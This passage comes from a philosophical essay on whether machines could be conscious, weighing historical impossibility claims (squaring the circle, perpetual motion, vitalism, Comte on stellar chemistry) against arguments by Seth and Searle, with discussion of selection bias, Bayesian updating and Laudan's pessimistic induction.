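3. The simple particles can pass through the ring, but the links and the catalyst cannot, so spare links collect inside.
4. Now and then a link in the ring decays. A spare one drifts into the gap and repairs it.

(In the 1990s Varela and Barry McMullin found that the published rules did not reliably produce this behaviour. The original program had contained an extra rule that the paper left out.)

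The simulated ring makes the parts that maintain it, which is roughly how Maturana and Varela described a cell. But its links are only entries in a computer's memory. If the ring falls apart for good, the computer runs just as well, whereas a cell that stops repairing its membrane dies. This difference is a good reason to agree with Seth that simulating a living creature does not create life. Someone who thinks life is purely a matter of organisation could answer that the ring also has something to lose, its place on the grid. That person and Seth would agree about everything that happens in the program but disagree about whether to call the ring alive.

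Making a simulation more detailed does not remove the disagreement. In 2012 a team at Stanford simulated the life cycle of a bacterium, including the activity of all 525 of its genes. The simulation predicted how the bacterium would grow, but it produced no protein and needed no food.

Artificial cells are different, because they contain real chemicals. In 2016 Craig Venter's institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, and its researchers did not know what 149 of them did. They could keep the cell alive without understanding why it needed nearly a third of its genes, so engineers might also copy what matters in a brain before anyone understands it. But the researchers had again put their genome into a cell that was already alive. Seth noted in 2025 that biologists had so far modified cells but not created one from scratch.

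If somebody does create an artificial living cell, that will prove the last vitalists wrong but not Seth, since the cell will be alive. A robot that rebuilt its own parts would be a harder test of his view. Schwitzgebel thinks that a robot could be autopoietic, and that desktop computers arguably are already. Seth could answer that such a robot would count as alive and so might be conscious, but his view would rule out consciousness in fewer machines if he counted more of them as alive.

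Kleiner notes in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that engineers already use predictive processing in AI and are building chips that work in continuous time. If biological naturalists define life by features like these, they may soon have to call some machines alive. If they instead use only features that machines do not yet have, they will have to revise the definition whenever engineers catch up. Defenders of vitalism could revise their claims in much the same way after Buchner's experiment.

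Kleiner proposes a definition of biological naturalism that avoids the word "life". Computational functionalists say that all creatures capable of pain share a certain kind of computational description. He widens this to any mathematical description, and defines biological naturalism as the claim that no such description captures what makes them capable of pain. This definition is too broad, because a dualist who thinks that pain belongs to an immaterial soul could accept it, and so could Driesch. It would also turn Seth's cautious forecast into a claim about every possible description, which nobody could establish by examining the ones we have.

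Work on hybrids raises a different doubt. The biologist Michael Levin's group has made small moving bodies out of human windpipe cells, which normally stay where they are. Seth cites them as evidence of how much living material can do. The reply *Diverse Intelligence* argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and the unexpected abilities of very simple systems, make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Noema's *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* likewise counts robots and AI among unconventional minds, along with cells, organs and cyborgs. Hybrids make it hard to draw a sharp line around life. But Levin's moving bodies consist entirely of living cells, so they aren't evidence that nonliving things can be conscious.

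Seth worries more about cerebral organoids, brain-like structures that biologists usually grow from human stem cells, than about new language models. Organoids are alive and contain real neurons, so we can ask whether they feel anything without first settling what counts as life. But they cannot report an experience or behave as if they had one, and biologists have no accepted test for whether an organoid is conscious.

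## Impossibility claims that held, and how much the failures prove

Most of the settled impossibility claims so far have failed. Others have held for centuries, and some of those began with no better support than the ones that failed. Any estimate of what the failures prove has to include the claims that held.

### Squaring the circle

To square a circle is to construct a square with exactly the same area, using only a straightedge and a pair of compasses. According to MacTutor's *Squaring the circle*, the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras worked on the problem in prison in the fifth century BC. Amateurs have since produced thousands of false solutions, as ThatsMaths' *Bloom's attempt to Square the Circle* (2016) notes. In 1882 the German mathematician Ferdinand Lindemann proved that there is no true one. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

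1. Start with a line one unit long. Finding where straight lines and circles cross takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots.
2. Every length that anyone can construct is therefore *algebraic*, which means that it solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The length √2, for example, solves x² − 2 = 0.
3. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square needs a side of √π. If √π were algebraic, π would be too.
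4. Lindemann proved that if a is algebraic and not zero, then eᵃ is not algebraic. (The number e is about 2.718.)
5. Leonhard Euler had shown that e^(iπ) = −1, where i is the square root of −1. Since −1 is algebraic, iπ cannot be. But i is algebraic, and multiplying two algebraic numbers always gives another, so π is not algebraic.

Lindemann's result rules out every way of squaring the circle with compass and straightedge, including those nobody has thought of. Driesch and Newcomb needed an argument of that kind but had only a list of designs they could picture. The result doesn't extend to other tools, and Archimedes had already squared the circle using a spiral.

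People were confident that the circle could not be squared long before anyone could prove it. *17th century arguments for the impossibility of the indefinite and the definite circle quadrature* (Lützen, 2014) describes how Descartes banned curves such as the spiral from his geometry because he was convinced of this. He was right about the circle, but his only argument was a claim of Aristotle's that the ratio between a straight line and a curved one cannot be known. William Neile disproved that claim in 1657, seven years after Descartes died, by finding a curve with exactly the same length as a straight line that anyone can construct.

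In 1667 the Scottish mathematician James Gregory published a faulty proof that squaring the circle is impossible. Christiaan Huygens, one of the best mathematicians of the time, attacked the proof and believed that π was algebraic. According to a 1701 volume of the Paris Academy of Sciences, geometers would long ago have agreed that the problem was insoluble if they had dared to decide without a complete proof.

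On 3 May 1775 the Academy resolved to examine no more solutions. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, explains that the occasion was a paper by a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who believed that the square root of a number is one eighth of it. The Academy had received more than three hundred papers on the subject since 1686. It gave four reasons for the ban:

- Gregory and Newton had shown the impossibility of a more general problem, that of finding the area of any slice of a circle.
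- More than seventy years' experience had taught the Academy that correcting circle-squarers did not persuade them.
- A false rumour of a large prize kept people trying.
- The obsession had ruined families.

Jacob thinks the Academy exaggerated the last point, because only about ten of the roughly 150 authors she identified behaved unreasonably. The first point did not settle the matter, because Lützen reports that the problem of the whole circle was still generally considered open at the time. The Academy was right, but it acted on partial results and a long run of failures, 107 years before the proof.

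### Perpetual motion

The same decision covered perpetual-motion machines, which are supposed to run for ever and do work without fuel. Nobody had yet established the law of conservation of energy. *Perpetual Movement*, an early encyclopaedia article, said only that there was "reason to think, from the principles of mechanics" that such a machine was impossible. Experts disagreed, and *Mechanical Appliances and Novelties of Construction* (Hiscox, 1927) names Bernoulli and several other mathematicians who thought perpetual motion possible.

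In the 1840s Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule and Hermann von Helmholtz supplied the missing law. A machine that completes a cycle ends in the state in which it began, so it stores no more energy than before:

work done in one cycle = energy supplied in one cycle

Inventors seeking perpetual motion liked wheels with shifting weights. A one-kilogram weight that falls a metre on one side of such a wheel releases 9.8 joules, and raising it again on the other side takes the same amount. No energy remains to drive a mill, and friction gradually stops the wheel.

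Museo Galileo's *The end of perpetual motion* notes that the founders of thermodynamics took the impossibility of perpetual motion as an axiom rather than proving it. Physicists supported the axiom by deducing consequences from it and confirming them. Museo Galileo also describes perpetual motion as extremely improbable rather than impossible in theory. That is true of a machine that runs on the random heat of its surroundings, because the law it would violate is statistical, but not of a machine that creates energy.

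A run of failures is better evidence of impossibility when a well-tested theory predicts each one. In 1775 the case against perpetual motion looked much like the chemists' case against artificial organic compounds, since both relied on many failed attempts. But mechanics could explain why perpetual motion wheels failed, because anyone who worked out the forces found that they balanced, whereas nobody could say what stopped a chemist from making sugar.

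### Lead into gold

Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold. In 1905, Phin's *The Seven Follies of Science* listed the transmutation of metals alongside squaring the circle and perpetual motion. By then, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had published evidence that radioactive elements turn into other elements.

A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons outside the nucleus and involve energies of a few electronvolts per atom, while removing a proton takes millions. So no acid or furnace can turn lead into gold, but a particle accelerator can. In 2025 physicists at CERN reported that near-collisions between lead nuclei had produced about 86 billion gold nuclei over four years, or about 29 trillionths of a gram.

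The claim that lead cannot become gold is false in general but true of chemical methods. The same distinction applies to Dreyfus's comparison of early AI with alchemy.

### Kant on space

Immanuel Kant provides a clearer example of a failed armchair claim than most of the vitalists do. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he held that the truths of Euclid's geometry are necessary and known without observation. One of them is that two straight lines cannot enclose a space. Kant admitted that the idea of such a figure contains no contradiction, but he thought its impossibility becomes clear only when someone tries to construct it, on paper or in the imagination.

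In the 1820s Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently worked out geometries in which one of Euclid's postulates is false, and later mathematicians showed that these are as consistent as Euclid's own. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Light follows the straightest path available, but near a large mass two such paths can separate and meet again. In 1979 astronomers found two images of the same quasar, whose light was reaching the earth around both sides of a galaxy.

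Kant's defenders reply that he was describing space as people perceive it, and that nobody has learned to picture two straight lines enclosing a region. They may be right, but then his claim no longer limits what physicists can discover. A sceptic about machine minds must likewise choose between a claim about people and a claim about machines. People may never be able to think of a machine as having experience, but that would leave open whether a machine has any.

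Mill said that people who denied the antipodes were repeating a habit of thought. Kant, by contrast, had a worked-out theory of why geometry was certain, and for more than a century physics gave nobody a reason to doubt it.

### Comte on the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could find the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars but would never "by any means" be able to study their chemical composition. The American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction* quotes his reason, which was that people can investigate the stars only by looking at them.

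That premise was reasonable. UNLV's *Auguste Comte* observes that the method that proved him wrong is itself a kind of looking. When astronomers spread sunlight into a spectrum, they see dark lines at particular colours. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff recognised that two of them matched the bright yellow lines that sodium gives off in a flame. A gas absorbs the same colours it emits when hot, so the sun's outer layers had to contain sodium. He and Robert Bunsen published the spectra of many elements in 1860, and Kirchhoff soon identified iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium in the sun as well.

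In *Auguste Comte's Blunder*, Hearnshaw (2010) adds that Joseph Fraunhofer had already studied these lines in 1814. Comte had apparently not read him. Measuring how much of each element a star contains took far longer. In 1864 William Huggins and William Miller reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran and were wrong about four of them. In 1925 Cecilia Payne estimated the amounts of 18 elements in the stars and found that hydrogen and helium were by far the most common, though she doubted this result. Hearnshaw thinks it took a full century to prove Comte wrong.

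University of Seville's *Comte and Hilbert* attributes Comte's mistake to a belief that science had little left to discover. The mathematician David Hilbert drew a larger lesson from it in a speech in Königsberg in September 1930. He said that Comte had failed to find an unsolvable problem because there are none, and he rejected du Bois-Reymond's *ignorabimus* by name. This is a very strong form of the ambitious version of the argument from past failures. The day before, at a conference in the same city, Kurt Gödel had announced that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a machine could list leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of formal logic, whether it is provable.

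Gödel's incompleteness theorem proves that there are things machines cannot do, and the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that it shows minds are not machines. He reasoned that a person can see the truth of a statement that a given machine cannot prove. But the statement is true only if the machine's reasoning is consistent, and people have no general way to tell whether it is. Turing had already remarked that nobody had shown people to be free of such limits.

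### The cases in one table

People's grounds for a claim can change over time, so the table below sorts each case by the grounds they had when they made the claim. Squaring the circle therefore appears three times. "Engineering forecast" includes any judgement based on the limits or failures of known methods, even one made by chemists or mathematicians.

| Ground | Who made the claim | What they denied | Outcome |
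|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Lindemann | Squaring the circle with straightedge and compasses | Held |
| Proof | Church and Turing | A mechanical test for every statement of logic | Held |
| Established law | Physicists since the 1840s | A machine that creates energy | Held |
| Established law | Physicists since the discovery of the nucleus | Turning lead into gold by chemical means | Held |
| Engineering forecast | Paris Academy | Squaring the circle | Held |
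| Engineering forecast | Paris Academy | Perpetual motion | Held |
| Engineering forecast | Some early chemists | Making organic compounds without organisms | Failed |
| Engineering forecast | Pasteur | Fermentation without living yeast | Failed |
| Engineering forecast | Newcomb | Human flight with known materials and engines | Failed |
| Engineering forecast | Dreyfus | Digital computers that always beat people at chess | Failed |
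| Engineering forecast | Turing's critics | Machines that do anything new | Failed |
| Engineering forecast | Seth | Conscious machines that are not alive (he calls them unlikely) | Open |
| Inability to imagine | Critics of the antipodes | People living on the far side of the earth | Failed |
| Inability to imagine | Newton and Descartes's followers | Gravity acting at a distance | Partly held |
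| Inability to imagine | Berkeley | Sound as a motion in the air | Failed |
| Inability to imagine | Blake and Goethe | Light as small particles | Hard to score |
| Inability to imagine | Grew | Life from arranged matter | Failed, except perhaps for sensation |
| Inability to imagine | Kant | A mechanical explanation of a blade of grass | Mostly failed |
| Inability to imagine | Kelvin | Plant growth from atoms alone | Failed |
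| Inability to imagine | Driesch | A machine that develops and reproduces | Failed |
| Inability to imagine | Lewes and, more cautiously, Broad | Deducing a compound's behaviour from its elements | Failed |
| Inability to imagine | Descartes | A machine that can converse | Failed |
| Inability to imagine | Descartes | Squaring the circle | Held |
| Inability to imagine | Kant | Space that breaks Euclid's rules | Failed |
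| Inability to imagine | Comte | Learning what stars are made of | Failed |
| Inability to imagine | Broad and du Bois-Reymond | Deducing experience from physics | Open |
| Disputed | Searle | Understanding from a program alone | Open |

Of the 14 claims that relied on an inability to imagine something, ten failed and one clearly held. The forecasts did better, and nothing backed by a proof or an established law failed. That last result is partly due to labelling, because people stop calling an argument a proof once they find a mistake in it. Gregory thought he had a proof. Kant thought Euclid's geometry was as certain as anything could be, so he would have disagreed with how the table classifies his claim. People who make impossibility claims are often poor judges of which kind of ground they have.

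### Failures are easier to remember

The table is not a random sample, because writers collected many of these cases for being failures. A famous scientist who wrongly called flying machines impossible makes a better story than one who correctly dismissed a rain-making scheme. Most impossibility claims that hold go unrecorded because they are dull.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that people remember 12 impossibility claims and that 9 of them failed, which gives a failure rate of 75 per cent. Now suppose that people remember 90 per cent of failures but only 10 per cent of the claims that held:

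failed: 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10

held: 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30

true failure rate: 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25 per cent

The same 12 remembered claims are consistent with a record in which most claims were right. The result depends heavily on the second guess, the share of the claims that held that people remember. If they remember half, only 6 claims held, and the failure rate is 62.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, so nobody can correct the real record this way.

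Counting different claims can reverse the lesson. The Paris Academy received more than three hundred papers claiming that squaring the circle was *possible*, and all of them were wrong. A historian who collected only such claims would conclude that people are much too ready to call things possible.

### What a discredited intuition is worth

Even if the record discredits people's intuitions about what is impossible, it only removes the doubt those intuitions created about machine minds. Suppose someone gives machine minds a 50 per cent chance of being possible. She then considers the Chinese room, feels strongly that no machine could understand anything, and drops to 10 per cent. Later she reads about Driesch and Kant and decides that such feelings are worthless as evidence. She should return to her original 50 per cent, not go up to 90.

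Her odds began at 1 to 1, and the intuition lowered them to 1 to 9. Discarding it multiplies the odds by 9, which returns them to 1 to 1. To reach 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, she would need new evidence as strong as the intuition had seemed, but in the opposite direction. The intuition could provide that evidence only if people found possible things inconceivable nine times as often as impossible ones.

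Usually the record would leave her unsure whether to trust the intuition. Suppose that a good intuition says "impossible" 10 per cent of the time when the thing is possible and 90 per cent of the time when it isn't, and that a worthless one says it half the time either way. If she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that hers is worthless:

odds = (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4 ÷ 0.6

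That is 2 to 3, so she should settle at 40 per cent. If she puts the chance that it is worthless at 25 per cent, the same calculation gives 20 per cent. How far she moves therefore depends on how bad the record is, and selective memory makes that hard to judge.

This calculation does not justify the starting figure of 50 per cent. Someone who had other reasons to start at 5 per cent would return to 5 per cent.

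### Which past cases count?

Calculating a failure rate from past cases requires choosing a reference class, the set of cases to count. John Venn illustrated the difficulty of choosing one in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose a stay in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. If John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, the two statistics support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

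The claim that no machine could have a mind also belongs to several classes: impossibility claims, claims about what mechanisms can do and, in some versions, claims about experience. Claims that a mechanism could never visibly do something have a very poor record, including those about sea urchin embryos and about chess. Nobody has settled a claim that physical processes could never produce or explain experience, so there is no record by which to judge that class.

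The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. If a sceptic denies that machines could converse or discover anything, such a class is available, and its record counts against the sceptic. If the sceptic instead denies that machines could have experiences, the narrowest class is empty, and the many cases in a wider class all lack the feature that the sceptic thinks matters. A defender of the argument from past failures can answer that every failed claim seemed special to the people who made it. That is a fair warning against special pleading, though some cases really are special.

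The cases also overlap. Chemists, embryologists and students of fermentation all held versions of vitalism, so it would be misleading to treat their mistakes as independent. It is also unclear how many failures to count. Of the seven vitalist claims LaPorte lists, three failed, and people still defend at least some version of the other four. A writer could therefore count the same history as one failure or as three failures in seven.

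### Laudan's pessimistic induction

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar inference, called the pessimistic induction. In "A Confutation of Convergent Realism" (1981), Larry Laudan argued against the view that a theory's success in explaining and predicting shows it to be at least roughly true. He listed once-successful theories that referred to things scientists no longer believe in, such as phlogiston, caloric (a supposed fluid of heat) and the ether. He suggested that for every successful past theory that still seems to refer to something real, one could find half a dozen that don't.

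Laudan uses a record of error to weaken success as evidence of truth, and the Churchlands use one to weaken inconceivability as evidence of impossibility. Both arguments are easier to defend in a modest form. Laudan's list makes it risky to infer truth from success, but it doesn't show that any current theory is false. Critics have objected to his sample, much as one might object to a list of failed impossibility claims. Ludwig Fahrbach, for example, argued that most scientific work dates from recent decades, and that the best theories of that period have survived.

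Laudan's list of once-successful theories that scientists later abandoned also includes vitalism. This is a reason to be careful about current theories, including the theory that minds are computations. Anyone who cites the history of science against sceptics about machine minds has to accept that it can also be used against the sceptics' opponents.

Strong pessimism would also make it harder to say which impossibility claims have failed. The verdict on action at a distance changed when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. Other verdicts are safer because they depend on what people observed. The Wrights flew and Buchner's yeast juice made alcohol, and a change in the theories of aerodynamics or chemistry would not alter either fact.

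Kyle Stanford proposed a version of the induction that fits the vitalists better. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists often eliminate every rival they can think of and accept the theory that remains, when the correct explanation is one that nobody has yet conceived. His main examples were nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Driesch's proofs have this form. Stanford's argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who rejects a few ways a machine might have a mind and concludes that there are no others. It is also a reason to distrust anyone who concludes that consciousness must be computation because no other theory looks better.

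### Is Searle's axiom a proof?

The third axiom of Searle's argument, that syntax is not enough for semantics, has a disputed place in the table. Searle held that it is a logical truth, which would put it with Lindemann's theorem and make the failed claims of Kant and Comte irrelevant to it. The Churchlands replied that it only seems obvious because people know so little about meaning, which would put it with the failures of imagination, or at least with claims that have no better support.

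Searle would need an argument with the same two parts as Lindemann's. Straightedge and compasses can produce only algebraic lengths, and Lindemann proved that √π is not algebraic. Turing's 1936 work gives Searle the first part, because it defined exactly what a program can compute. For the second part, nobody has identified a property that understanding must have and that no running program could produce.

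Searle could object that he doesn't need a theorem, because formal symbols have no meaning by definition. But, as his critics replied, that definition applies only to symbols in the abstract, not to a running machine.

The version of the axiom that would refute strong AI is therefore unproved, as the impossibility of squaring the circle was in 1775. The Paris Academy turned out to be right about the circle, and Searle may be right too. Even if he is, his claim would rule out only one way of making a mind. Archimedes squared the circle by using a spiral as well as straightedge and compasses, and Searle always allowed that a machine might think by some means other than its program.
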